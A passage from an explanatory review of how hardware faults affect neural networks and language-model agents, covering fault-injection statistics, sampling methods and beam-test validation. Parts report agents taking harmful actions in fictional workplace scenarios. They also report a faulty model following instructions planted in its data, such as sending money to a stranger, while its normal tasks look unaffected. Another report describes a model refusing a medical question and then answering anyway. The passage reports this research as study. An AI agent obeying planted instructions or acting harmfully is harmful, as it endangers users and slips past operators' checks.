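The researchers also tested 89 medical questions that the model had been instructed to refuse. The flip changed 17% of the refusals, but only 12 of 2,670 test cases became harmful, all on two questions. In those cases the model refused and then gave a medical opinion anyway, for example by linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow. Checking only for a refusal would have missed them.

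Scoring answers as right or wrong ignores writing quality. Sun and colleagues found that faults could make a model's text significantly worse even when the model seemed resilient as measured by accuracy. This might matter a lot for a program that writes letters or reports, though it matters little for a multiple-choice test.

### Agents

An agent is a language model that repeatedly requests an action, such as sending a message, reads the result and decides what to do next. A wrong output partway through may do no lasting damage if the agent corrects it, but it may also have consequences before anyone reads the final answer.

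In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks and introduced a fault in more than 4,300 of those runs. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one random weight and left them flipped until the run ended. They used three models with 27 to 30 billion parameters.

Agents sometimes recovered from a malformed tool call, a request for an action in a form the software can't use. Depending on the model, they completed the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of runs with such an error. Some noticed that nothing had happened and tried again, while others compared their request with the tool's specification and fixed it. Agents never recovered when the model got stuck repeating one token until it reached its length limit.

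The recovery rates need to be compared with each model's success rate without faults. Qwen3.6-27B completed only 56% of these tasks without a fault, so its recovery rate of 24.4% is a little under half of its normal success rate. It is also unclear how many of the malformed calls the faults caused. The paper gives an error rate of 61.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.3% for Granite4.1-30B, but doesn't give either model's rate without faults. Two flipped bits in one weight out of 27 billion seem unlikely to cause so many errors, so Qwen3.8-27B probably makes many of them on healthy hardware.

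A faulty run can also waste computation without being dangerous. In a set of smart-home tasks, the faults lowered accuracy only from 75.6% to 71.4% but raised average output length by 51%. Across all three sets of tasks, nearly all the extra text came from runs that got stuck on one token. Under other faults, the agent still wrote fluently and made valid requests, but the requests were wrong, as when it misread a number or sent a report to the wrong person. These errors may be the hardest to catch, and the paper gives examples but doesn't report how many there were.

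#### Harmful actions

One set of tasks put the models in fictional workplace situations where they could choose to do something harmful. The share of runs with a harmful action was:

| Model | Without a fault | With a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

The rate rose for one model and fell slightly for the other two. Rubey and colleagues report no significance tests, and they say that future work needs better statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation. The fault-free rates are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests there may have been as few as 18 fault-free runs per model. In that case a single run would move the rate by 5.6 points, more than either of the two decreases. Even the increase of 8.9 points could easily be due to chance. The table is therefore only weak evidence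 about whether faults make models behave more harmfully.

Agents vary a lot between identical runs, even without a fault. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that a coding agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they used. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their analysis implies that detecting a two-point difference on 500 tasks takes about nine runs of each task, and a one-point difference about 36. Rubey and colleagues had 8 to 13 fault-free runs per task, so the 4.2-point drop on the smart-home tasks may well be real if there were enough of those tasks.

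#### One bad fault in a good average

Another set of tasks tested whether agents would follow instructions planted in the data they read, such as a message telling them to send money to a stranger. On average, the faults made almost no difference. Qwen3.6-27B followed the planted instructions in 32.7% of runs without a fault and 32.5% of runs with one.

The team then took one fault that had caused a failure and tested the model with that fault on every task in the set. The damaged model followed the planted instructions 43.0% of the time, up from 31.0%. On tasks involving the messaging program Slack, the rate rose from 57.0% to 92.0%. The model still completed its normal tasks about as often as before (58.0%, compared with 56.0%), so an operator who checked only those tasks would not have noticed the fault.

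This would have been very hard to see in the average over random faults. If one fault in 100 raised the rate by 12 points and the others did nothing, the average would rise by 0.12 points. The test shows that the same fault can do damage on many different tasks, but it can't show how common such faults are, because the team picked this one for having already caused a failure. In a real system, the harm would continue until someone reloaded the weight.

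### A probability or an expected cost

The criteria so far mostly sort outputs into harmful and harmless, which makes the severity term a probability. The alternative is to assign each outcome a severity value and calculate the average. Geissler and colleagues' risk formula does this, as does a similar one from Omland and colleagues. In their traffic-camera study, however, Geissler and colleagues set the severity of every mistake to either 0 or 1, which turns the average severity back into a probability.

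Using a threshold avoids having to decide how many times worse one mistake is than another. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks (2018)* grades traffic mistakes with plus signs, giving four for mistaking a pedestrian for background and two for mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle, but it doesn't give the plus signs numerical values. Suppose one faulty chip makes the network mistake two pedestrians for background, and another makes it mistake ten pedestrians for vehicles. If each plus sign counts as one point, the first chip scores 8 and the second 20. If mistaking a pedestrian for background counts as 100 points instead, the first chip scores 200 and is now the worse of the two. A threshold also fits the car-safety standard, which limits the rate of a defined hazard.

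The main weakness of a threshold is that all errors above it count as equally bad and all errors below it as harmless. The result can also depend heavily on where the threshold is set. For activation faults in YOLOv3, raising it from 0 to 15% of the image halved the result. An expected cost distinguishes small mistakes from disasters, and a company can compare it directly with the price of better protection.

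A graded measure can also reduce the number of faults that need to be injected, because runs in which the label didn't change still provide information. *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) used the change in cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Finding the most vulnerable parts of ResNet-50 took about a tenth as many injected faults with this measure as with changed labels.

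But the loss does not measure how harmful an error is. If a fault lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises by 0.41 and the label stays correct. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.48, the loss rises by only 0.06, but another class may now have the highest score. Mahmoud and colleagues treat a changed label as the more accurate measure for a classifier and use the loss as a faster substitute.

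Averages are also hard to interpret when a few faults cause most of the damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small language model in which about three in every 10,000 weight bits flipped at random, far more than a particle strike would cause. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Most trials stayed near the normal level, but 26 (5.2%) exceeded 100, and the worst reached 6,442. That single trial adds about 13 to the average of all 500. Without it, the average would have been much better, but the share of trials above 100 would have fallen only from 5.2% to 5.0%.

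For most purposes it is better to report the probability at several thresholds, as Qutub and colleagues do for the area of ghost objects. If $X$ is the cost of a fault and is never negative, its expected value is

$$E[X] = \int_0^\infty P(X > L)\, dL,$$

where $L$ is the threshold. With whole-number costs, the integral becomes a simple sum. Suppose that out of 1,000 faults, 20 cost at least one point, 8 cost at least two, and 1 costs three. The total cost is 20 + 8 + 1 = 29 points, or 0.029 per fault. Someone who has the three counts can calculate this average, but someone who has only the average can't recover the counts. The same 0.029 could come from 29 minor mistakes or from one disaster that costs 29 points.

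## How many simulated faults are needed

Once an engineer has set a threshold for harm, every injected fault gives a yes-or-no result, and the share of yeses estimates the harm rate. The estimate varies by chance from one batch of faults to the next. If the true rate is $p$ and the engineer injects $n$ faults chosen independently at random, the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard deviations of $p$. Setting that distance equal to the desired margin $e$ gives

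$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}.$$

The engineer doesn't know $p$ in advance, but $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is 0.5, so assuming 0.5 never underestimates the number of injections needed. For a margin of error of one percentage point, that number is $1.96^2 \times 0.25 / 0.01^2$, or 9,604.

Leveugle and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, adapted the formula to a finite list of $N$ possible faults:

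$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2 \, \dfrac{N-1}{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}}.$$

Once the list of possible faults is long, making it longer barely increases the number of injections needed. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, used this formula to plan tests of stuck bits in the weights of two networks. A layer with 27,648 possible faults required 7,128 injections, and one with 205 million required 9,604.

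### When harm is rare

A margin of error of one percentage point is useless if the harm rate is 0.3%, because the result could be anything from 0 to 1.3%. For that rate and margin, the sample-size formula gives only 115 injections, and there is a 71% chance that none of them would be harmful.

The worst-case sample of 9,604 faults would give a smaller margin than its nominal one, because rare events vary less. If 0.3% of faults were harmful, the sample would contain about 29 harmful cases and the margin would be 0.11 percentage points. The upper end of the interval, 0.41%, would still be about twice the lower end, 0.19%.

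For rare events, the precision of the estimated harm rate depends almost entirely on the number of harmful cases observed. With $k$ harmful cases, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so 100 cases give a relative error of 10%. If the harm rate is 0.3%, observing 100 harmful cases takes about 33,000 injections and gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.24% to 0.36%. Halving the error takes four times as many injections.

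Doing 33,000 runs is practical in software but not in a circuit simulation. Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues (2021), in *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches*, cite a seven-layer network that takes about 25 minutes per inference at the hardware level. At that speed, the runs would take more than a year and a half on one simulator.

One way to avoid an oversized sample is to start with a small one, use the observed failure rate to calculate how many more faults to inject, and repeat until the margin of error is small enough. *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on two image classifiers. For a margin of 0.01 percentage points, the method needed about 66% fewer injections than the worst-case formula for ResNet-20 and 90% fewer for MobileNetV2.

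The danger is stopping the injections too early. At 99% confidence, a first batch with a margin of five points contains about 670 injections. If the failure rate is 0.16%, the batch has about a one in three chance of containing no failures. The observed rate and the margin calculated from it are then both zero, although the engineer has learned very little.

If none of $n$ independent injections causes harm, the "rule of three" puts a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ on the harm rate. For a harm rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ injections is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$, which falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. After 3,000 injections without harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.1%. The same calculation gave the ceiling of 86 FIT on transient faults at ByteDance.

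### How errors combine in a product

The final estimate also depends on the occurrence term, which has an error of its own. If the three terms have small relative errors $a$, $b$ and $c$, the product is off by a factor of $(1+a)(1+b)(1+c)$, or about $1 + a + b + c$. When the estimates are independent, the variances of these errors add, so

$$r^2 \approx r_{\text{occurrence}}^2 + r_{\text{exposure}}^2 + r_{\text{severity}}^2,$$

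where each $r$ is a relative standard error.

Because the errors are squared, the largest one dominates. Suppose that the errors are 50% for occurrence, 5% for exposure and 20% for severity. The combined error is about 54%. Injecting ten times as many faults would reduce it only to 50%, whereas halving the error in the occurrence term would reduce it to 32%. The raw fault rates that He and colleagues and Tyagi and colleagues assumed for flip-flops differ by a factor of 12, so in practice the occurrence term may well be the weakest. (For errors that large the approximation fails, and it is better to add the errors of the logarithms.)

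Splitting a harm rate into exposure and severity leaves its precision unchanged. Suppose 33,333 injections change 333 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The relative errors are 5.5% for exposure and 8.4% for severity, which combine to 10%, the same as for the harm rate measured directly. The split does save work if people have to judge the outputs, since they need to read only the 333 that changed. If they read a random 50 of those instead, the relative error in severity rises to about 22% and accounts for most of the error in the harm rate.

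### Injections that are not independent

These formulas assume that each injection is an independent trial, but experimenters often reuse the same faults and test inputs. In their coding task, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped the highest mantissa bit at 30 places in the cache and tested each flip on the same 226 programming problems. Of the 6,780 combinations, 20 were harmful. The simple formula gives a harm rate of 0.0029 ± 0.0013.

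But all 20 harmful cases came from four problems. A different set of 226 problems might have contained none like these four, or ten of them. The simple formula leaves out this variation because it treats the 20 cases as independent.

Yamamoto and Matsuura therefore used a two-way cluster bootstrap. It draws 30 fault locations at random from the original 30, with repeats allowed, does the same for the 226 problems, and recalculates the harm rate from all the combinations of the two. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which here runs from 0 to 0.0080. The interval reaches zero because about 2% of resamples contain none of the four problems, and some others contain them only with fault locations that caused no harm on them. It is about three times as wide as the simple interval. Since width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 6,780 combinations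 gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones would.

Testing more flips on the same problems would have made the estimate only slightly more precise. Adding questions helps more. On the trivia task, 92 questions and 30 flips gave a harm rate of 0.0069, with an interval from 0 to 0.0203. With 2,160 new questions and the same number of flips, the rate was 0.0031, with an interval from 0.0017 to 0.0048.

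Studies of image networks have the same problem when they use few images. *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* used a large sample of 9,604 faults but tested each on only 37 handwritten digits or, for the object detector, seven photographs. The margin of one point applies only to those images. One photograph, a crowded scene with several horses, had noticeably more serious errors than the other six.

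### Sampling each layer or bit separately

A sample spread evenly over a whole network can estimate the overall harm rate but may reveal almost nothing about individual layers. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, compared several ways of sampling stuck bits in the weights of ResNet-20, with a margin of one point at 99% confidence:

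| Sampling | Injections in the first layer | Total injections |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network at once | 27 | 16,625 |
| Each layer separately | 10,389 | 307,650 |
| Each bit position in each layer, assuming $p = 0.5$ | 26,272 | 4,885,760 |
| The same, with a guessed $p$ for each bit position | 2,732 | 207,837 |
| Every possible fault | 27,648 | 17,174,144 |

With 27 injections, the worst-case margin for the first layer is about 25 percentage points. Sampling every group separately fixes this but requires many injections if the engineer assumes the worst-case $p$ for each one. The team guessed $p$ from how much a flip in each bit position changes the weights on average, scaling the guesses from 0 for the smallest change to 0.5 for the largest. This cut the number of injections by a factor of 23. As a check, the team also tested every possible fault, which took 37 days. Gavarini, Ruospo and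 Sanchez (2023) report in *A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks* that a properly designed sample of this kind needed only 0.07% of the possible faults in U-Net, while a badly specified one missed some of the network's critical parts.

To get an overall rate, the engineer must weight each group's harm rate by the group's share of real faults. This is called stratified sampling. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, studied confidence limits for it in fault-tolerant computers. With the right weights, a poor guess of $p$ makes the margin wider than planned but doesn't bias the result, unless a group gets no injections because its guessed rate is zero. In that case, the total leaves out that group's harm.

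Having to check the apparently safe groups also limits the saving. In an invented example, flips in the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number are harmful 9.6% of the time and other flips never are, so the overall harm rate is 0.3%. About 1,000 injections into that one bit would yield 100 harmful cases. But the engineer doesn't know that the other 31 bits are harmless. If 3,000 injections into them caused no harm, their harm rate could still be as high as 0.1%, a third of the overall rate. Lowering that limit to 0.03% takes 10,000 harmless injections. The whole test then needs about 11,000 injections instead of 33,000, a threefold saving.

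Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, also group faults by the value they corrupt, since the damage from a flip depends on the value as well as the bit position. For each layer and bit position, their program divides the range of values into intervals within which a flip causes a similar change. It gives each interval a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1, based on the size of that change, and assigns injections in proportion to

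$$W \sqrt{r(1-r)},$$

where $W$ is the share of values in the interval. Common intervals get more injections, as do those where the outcome is hardest to predict.

For activation faults in five networks, this approach needed 17 to 72 times fewer injections than the method with a guessed $p$ for each bit position. For weight faults the average reduction was smaller, a factor of 11, because weights vary less. On ResNet8, which is small enough to test exhaustively, the time fell from over seven hours to 28 minutes, and the average errors stayed within the one-point margin.

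The score $r$ can also be too close to 0 or 1, in which case the interval gets hardly any injections, whatever its real harm rate. Bires and colleagues tried 88 settings of the scoring formula on ResNet8, and 28 of them missed the one-point margin for at least one combination of layer and bit. The failures came from settings that pushed the scores sharply towards 0 or 1. The team could identify them only because it had the exhaustive results, which an engineer with a larger network wouldn't have.

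### Importance sampling

Importance sampling works without fixed groups. The engineer picks fault $j$ with a convenient probability $q(j)$ instead of its true probability $p(j)$, and then corrects for the difference:

$$\text{harm rate} \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{p(j_i)}{q(j_i)} \, h(j_i).$$

Here $K$ is the number of injections, $j_i$ is the fault chosen for injection $i$, and $h$ is 1 if the result is harmful and 0 otherwise. In the 32-bit example, the highest exponent bit receives one fault in 32. If the engineer aims half of the injections at it, each harmful result from that bit counts as 1/16 of a result.

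*Thales*, by Tyagi and colleagues, uses this method to estimate a network's accuracy after a fault, taking the true probabilities from its probability-transfer formula. Testing every fault site in MobileNet would take an estimated 111 years at one second each. The paper instead samples sites in proportion to the true probability multiplied by a rough guess of the accuracy that would remain. The guess assumes that a fault lowers accuracy by 15 points in the highest exponent bit, by 8 points in the next four, and not at all in the rest. This converged faster than the other methods tested. Uniform sampling with the same correction hadn't converged after several thousand samples on the three larger networks, and it gave accuracies above 100%, which is possible because a few samples with very large weights can dominate the sum.

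The estimates also guided an automated search for resilient network designs. Importance sampling added 25.5% to the search time, while uniform sampling almost doubled it.

A bad guess slows convergence but doesn't bias the estimate, provided that every fault that matters has some chance of being picked. The choice of which quantity to estimate matters more. Tyagi and colleagues counted an estimate as converged when it was within 0.3% of the true accuracy, an error as large as the harm rate in the examples above. Sampling in proportion to the remaining accuracy also picks the most dangerous bits slightly less often than their true probabilities would. To estimate a harm rate, the engineer should sample in proportion to the expected harm instead. But under the guess that most bits do no damage, those bits would then never be tested. Reserving some injections for faults drawn with their true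 probabilities avoids this.

### Replacing injections with arithmetic

Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVigor+*, avoid most injections by separating two questions: how large an error has to be to change the label, and how many bit flips cause an error that large. For a single value in a layer's output, the method works as follows:

1. Add errors of various sizes, all powers of two, and run the rest of the network to find the smallest positive and negative errors that change the label.
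2. Calculate the error that each possible flip in the value's inputs would cause. This is a multiplication by a weight and doesn't require running the network.
3. Count the share of flips whose error passes either threshold.

Suppose a value has 100 inputs of 32 bits each, giving 3,200 possible flips. If 90 of them exceed the positive threshold and 30 exceed the negative one, the probability that a flip changes the label is 120/3,200, or 3.75%. Finding the thresholds took about six runs of the network per value on average. The method treats a faulty weight similarly, but adds the error to a whole channel of the output.

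Combined with sampling 10% of the channels, this took 14.9 to 26.9 times fewer runs than the statistical method with a guessed $p$ for each bit position. Analyzing ResNet-34 took about 46 minutes on one GPU.

The method introduces an inaccuracy that a larger sample can't remove. Its estimated probabilities differed from those of full fault injection in 15% of the channels by an average of 0.82 to 0.98 percentage points, depending on the network. Ahmadilivani and colleagues attribute this to the method rounding errors to powers of two and assuming that very large errors always change the label, which they sometimes don't. The effects of rounding may partly cancel across channels, but the assumption about large errors always pushes the estimate up.

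The team considers an average error below one percentage point acceptable, but one point is about three times a harm rate of 0.3%. The method is therefore better suited to finding vulnerable layers than to estimating a small harm rate. An engineer could also use its results to choose where to inject real faults, then correct for that choice with importance-sampling weights. Errors in the method would then require extra injections instead of biasing the estimate.

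## Checking the combined estimate against measurements

Injecting more faults reduces random error, but the combined estimate can still be far off if the fault model is wrong or the estimate omits part of the chip. To check the estimate, researchers run the whole program on the chip in a neutron beam, count the wrong outputs, and compare the measured rate with the product of the separately estimated terms.

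### A two-level estimate for GPU programs

Hari, Rech and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, split the estimate at the point where a GPU instruction writes its result. They measured how often particle strikes make an instruction's result wrong, then injected the same kinds of wrong result into complete programs to see how often the output changed. In simplified notation, their formula is

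$$\text{FIT} = s \sum_n f_n \sum_m R_{nm} \, P_{nm}.$$

Here $f_n$ is the share of executed instructions that are of type $n$. $R_{nm}$ is the rate at which strikes cause error pattern $m$, such as one flipped bit, in instructions of that type. $P_{nm}$ is the probability that such an error silently changes the program's output. The formula includes the factor $s$, the number of instructions the GPU issues per clock cycle, because a busier GPU has more circuits in use for a strike to hit. $R$ is an occurrence term for wrong instruction results, and $P$ is the matching exposure term. The formula has no severity term because the team counted any difference in the output.

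Suppose that half of a program's instructions are integer additions and half are floating-point multiply-adds. Their measured rates are 0.70 and 0.69 in the team's relative units. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 20% of wrong additions and 50% of wrong multiply-adds change the output. The weighted sum is then about 0.24, and multiplying by two instructions per cycle gives a program rate of about 0.49. Assuming that every wrong result changes the output would give 1.39, nearly three times as much.

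Checking every instruction during the beam test would have slowed the test programs too much. Instead, one program ran a chain of about 45 integer additions, each using earlier sums, and checked only the last sum. If that sum was wrong, the program saved all the earlier ones so the team could see which addition had failed and which bits had flipped. To estimate $P$, the team injected over 115,000 faults into 18 programs.

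They also ran four of these programs in the beam, and the predicted rates of silent corruption fell within the 95% confidence intervals. This is encouraging, but the intervals are wide enough to allow sizeable errors. The measured rates for most instruction types were uncertain by 27% to 58%. None of the four programs is a neural network. The team measured both the instruction rates and the program rates on the same GPU model, so some errors could have cancelled out.

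When only the beam results for single instructions were used, assuming that every wrong result reached the output, the rates for six of the 18 programs were more than ten times those of the full estimate. When only the injection results were used, two of the five programs that looked most vulnerable were not among the full estimate's top five. Hari and colleagues conclude that either step alone can overestimate the rate. Their direct evidence concerns only the beam step, because injections alone give a probability, which can't be compared with a rate.

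### Predictions for fifteen programs

In 2021, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues made a larger comparison using 15 programs, including the object detectors YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, on two generations of GPU. For their prediction, they again multiplied measured instruction rates by injection results, then scaled the product by how fully each program used the GPU.

Most predictions for silent corruption were within a factor of five of the measured rate. For a prediction of 2 FIT, the measured rate would usually be between 0.4 and 10 FIT. Of 38 predictions, 25 were too low, which is unsurprising because the method left out some instruction types and many parts of the GPU.

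The predictions for the two neural networks were less accurate than most. On the older GPU with ECC off, the measured rate for YOLOv2 was 12 times the prediction, while the prediction for YOLOv3 was seven times the measured rate. Because these errors go in opposite directions, the predicted ratio between the two networks' rates is wrong by a factor of 84.

The paper's average errors are much smaller, as low as 0.5 for one set of predictions, but they are misleading. The team recorded underestimates as positive ratios and overestimates as negative ones, so they partly cancel in the average. For example, the two YOLO errors, 12 and −7, would average 2.5.

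Predictions for crashes and other detected errors failed completely. On average, the measured rate exceeded the prediction by these factors:

| GPU | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler (K40c) | 120 | 629 |
| Volta (V100) | 60 | 46,700 |

Most crashes appear to start in places that the injection tools can't reach, such as the hardware scheduler, the instruction cache and the link between the GPU and the main processor. The gap between the estimate and the measurements probably widens with ECC on because the method doesn't count the runs that ECC stops.

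The pattern is similar on ordinary processors. Bodmann, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Error Effects on Arm Microprocessors*, compared beam tests with detailed processor simulations. The simulations gave accurate rates of silent corruption but only lower bounds on the crash rate.

All these checks cover only transient faults. Checking an estimate for permanent faults would require comparing the predicted and observed error rates of each chip in a collection with known defects, like ByteDance's.

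### The case against separate layers

Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, whose software-level estimates put 13 of 45 pairs of programs in the wrong order, also tested whether such estimates can show that a protection works. They added a software protection to two programs. It duplicates instructions and encodes data so that the program can detect silent errors. For sha, the share of faults that caused silent corruption or a crash was:

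| Where the fault entered | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| A single instruction | 87.4% | 26.3% |
| Registers and memory visible to software | 73.0% | 19.2% |
| Any of five hardware structures | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The protection cuts failures by a factor of 3.3 or 3.8 when measured in software, but makes them 30% more common when measured from the hardware up. The protected program crashes more, which the paper attributes to its longer running time. The protection also covers only the program's own code, not the operating system, which takes up about a fifth of the running time.

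The 30% increase could be due to chance. The hardware figure depends mostly on the L2 cache, by far the largest of the five structures. The sample of 2,000 faults there leaves each figure uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points. But a real 3.8-fold improvement would have lowered the failure share to 0.6%, which the data rule out. The protected program also takes 2.1 times as long to run, so 2.1 times as many particles hit the chip. If the 30% increase is real, a protected run is about 2.7 times as likely to fail as an unprotected one.

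Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *GPU Reliability Assessment*, found more reversals on GPUs. They injected faults into the registers, caches and shared memory of a simulated GPU, and separately into instruction results on a real one. The two methods gave opposite rankings of which program was more vulnerable in 23 of 55 pairs (42%). When they compared only cache faults with errors in loaded data, which should be a closer match, 58% of the pairs were reversed, more than the 50% expected by chance.

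The protection tested in the paper runs every calculation three times and takes a majority vote. This eliminated silent corruption in the software-level test, but some remained in the simulation because faults in finished results can bypass the program and its vote. The paper says that the protection frequently made programs more vulnerable overall, but it names only two of 23 program parts where this happened in the simulation. Tripling the work also roughly triples the running time, so the protection has to cut the failure probability per fault by about two-thirds to keep the failure probability per run from rising.

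How much this undermines an estimate that multiplies several terms depends on what the software figure measures. Software injection always corrupts a value that an instruction has just produced, but a particle can also hit an empty register. Suppose program A fills 10% of the registers and 60% of faults in those registers cause a failure, while program B fills 50% and 30% of faults in them cause a failure. Software injection would rank A as more vulnerable, but when hits on empty registers are counted, 6% of faults cause a failure in A and 15% in B. Many of Yang's reversals may have this cause. The reversals show that one factor alone ranks programs badly, but the formulas tested in the beam also include how busy the GPU is. Even those formulas leave out faults that bypass the program.

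Both papers call the full simulation the ground truth, but neither checks it against measurements from a particle beam. Yang's team used an unofficial simulator and assumed that memory had no protection. On a V100 with error correction (ECC) turned on, the hardware would correct most of the faults they injected. Particle strikes on the arithmetic and control circuits, which their simulation doesn't cover, would then matter more.

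### Rankings of protections and networks

For neural networks, too, the choice of the best protection can depend on where the faults enter. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, tested three protections for image classifiers, all of which limit how large activations can become. On a real GPU, they simulated a bit stuck at 0 or 1 in the inputs or outputs of an arithmetic unit and counted how often it changed a value. They then flipped bits in the network's weights at similar rates. For ResNet-18, the accuracy at the higher of two error rates was:

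| Protection | No fault | Flipped weight bits | Stuck bit in an arithmetic unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 30.7% | 67.3% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 84.1% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 72.8% | 30.6% | 71.7% |
| Ranger | 88.1% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

The order is almost exactly reversed. Ranger is the best choice for faulty weights but the worst for a faulty arithmetic unit, where it does much worse than no protection. At the lower error rate, however, Ranger does best in both tests.

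The results for MobileNetV2 are harder to interpret. Swap ReLU6 works better when software injection flips weight bits, but Ranger works better when it corrupts activations or arithmetic units. The paper's text and conclusion also contradict each other about which protection works better under each method. One protected network scored higher with faults than without them, which is a sign of noise. The experiment shows that the ranking can change, but not which ranking is correct for real defects, because the team didn't test any defective chips.

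Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, injected faults into an AMD accelerator built on a reprogrammable chip. A memory on this chip defines the circuit, so a flipped bit there can change the circuit until someone reloads the memory. The team tested 14 image classifiers with 5,000 faults each, running 500 images per fault, and then injected faults into the weights and activations in software. Leaving out crashes, their averages convert into the terms used here as follows:

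| Where the fault entered | Exposure: any label or confidence score changed | Severity: at least one label changed, given any change | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator circuit | 12.8% | 98% | 12.5% |
| Weights | 99.9% | 50% | 49.7% |
| Activations | 77.2% | 25% | 19.2% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software injection underestimates the impact of faults. It does underestimate severity, but it overestimates exposure by a larger factor, so the product of the two is higher than the one for the circuit. The products aren't directly comparable, however, because many bits in the accelerator's configuration memory control nothing.

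The software results varied widely across the 14 networks, but the circuit results were nearly the same for all of them. An engineer who used weight injection to choose the most resilient network might therefore gain nothing on this accelerator. Some of the variation in software may come from the number format, since the software networks used 32-bit floating-point numbers and the accelerator used 8-bit integers.

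Tonetto and colleagues used 8-bit integers in both of their tests but found a different network most vulnerable when they simulated the circuit, so the number format can't explain the change.

### Where the errors come from

#### The wrong fault model

In Hari's beam tests, none of the wrong multiply-add results had just one flipped bit. About 37% had two, and the rest had three or more. Neural networks rely heavily on multiply-adds, so injecting single flips misrepresents faults in one of their most important operations. In Hari's injections, flipping two bits instead of one hardly changed the outcomes, but replacing the whole result with a random value often did.

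In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos and Kritikakou (2022) found that YOLOv3's rate of wrong detections in a neutron beam was 8.66 times the rate estimated from single-bit injection. When they injected more complex errors taken from circuit simulations, the estimate came very close to the beam result. Engineers can also take error patterns from radiation tests. In *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors*, a software emulator that used such patterns reproduced the faulty behaviour of image networks in a radiation beam.

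Single-bit injection can overestimate the rate as well as underestimate it. The 2021 prediction for YOLOv3 also used single-bit flips, and it was seven times too high.

#### Missing hardware structures

An estimate that leaves out a structure in effect gives it a failure rate of zero. This may matter little for silent corruption, because Hari and colleagues traced most wrong results from instructions to the circuits that execute them. The omission matters more for crashes, because the team traced most of the hangs and crashes in its tests to parts of the GPU that don't belong to any one instruction, such as those that communicate with the main processor. In the beam test of integer additions, 71% of the recorded events were hangs or crashes.

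*RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* describes a study of permanent faults in an accelerator's grid of processing elements, where stalls, time-outs and early terminations were more common than losses of accuracy.

#### The wrong weights

The rates that Hari and colleagues measured per issued instruction differ by a factor of almost five between branches and integer multiply-adds. Chai and colleagues' summed estimate for language models weights each instruction type by how often it runs, but not by how often strikes corrupt it. It therefore estimates the average effect of a corrupted instruction rather than the average effect of a strike. This average can be wrong even if each probability is correct, as in the example with exponent and mantissa flips.

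The weights also have to reflect how the program uses the chip. Two programs in the 2021 comparison, NW and CCL, left much of the GPU idle, and the rates predicted for them were far from the measured ones. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues suspect that most of the errors in these programs came from thread and memory management, which the formula leaves out.

#### Terms from different workloads

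The YOLO predictions for the older GPU combined its instruction rates with fault-injection results from the newer one, because the tools couldn't inject faults into NVIDIA's closed libraries on the older GPU. The team expected this substitution to reduce accuracy only slightly, but it may explain part of the 12-fold and sevenfold errors, since the libraries can run different code on each GPU.

A similar substitution seems to have caused a larger error. The injection tool couldn't corrupt 16-bit arithmetic, so the team used results from the 32-bit version of each program. This worked for most programs, but the prediction for a heat simulation called Hotspot was 27 times too high. The team suggests that Hotspot's repeated calculations smooth out errors.

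The compiler also affects the estimated failure probability. Two injection tools that needed different compiler versions gave probabilities that differed by 18% on average, and by a factor of 2.6 for CCL. The compilers had produced different GPU instructions from the same source code.

### When a rough estimate is enough

Defenders of these methods can reply that an engineer rarely needs the exact rate. A rough total may be enough to show that a chip meets its failure budget or that one design is better than another.

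The argument about budgets works for silent corruption if the margin is large. Suppose the limit is 10 FIT and the estimate is 1 FIT. If the true rate were five times the estimate, it would be 5 FIT, still within the limit. But an error as large as the one for YOLOv2 would put it at 12 FIT, so even a tenfold margin isn't always safe. For crashes, no practical margin would cover the errors in the 2021 study.

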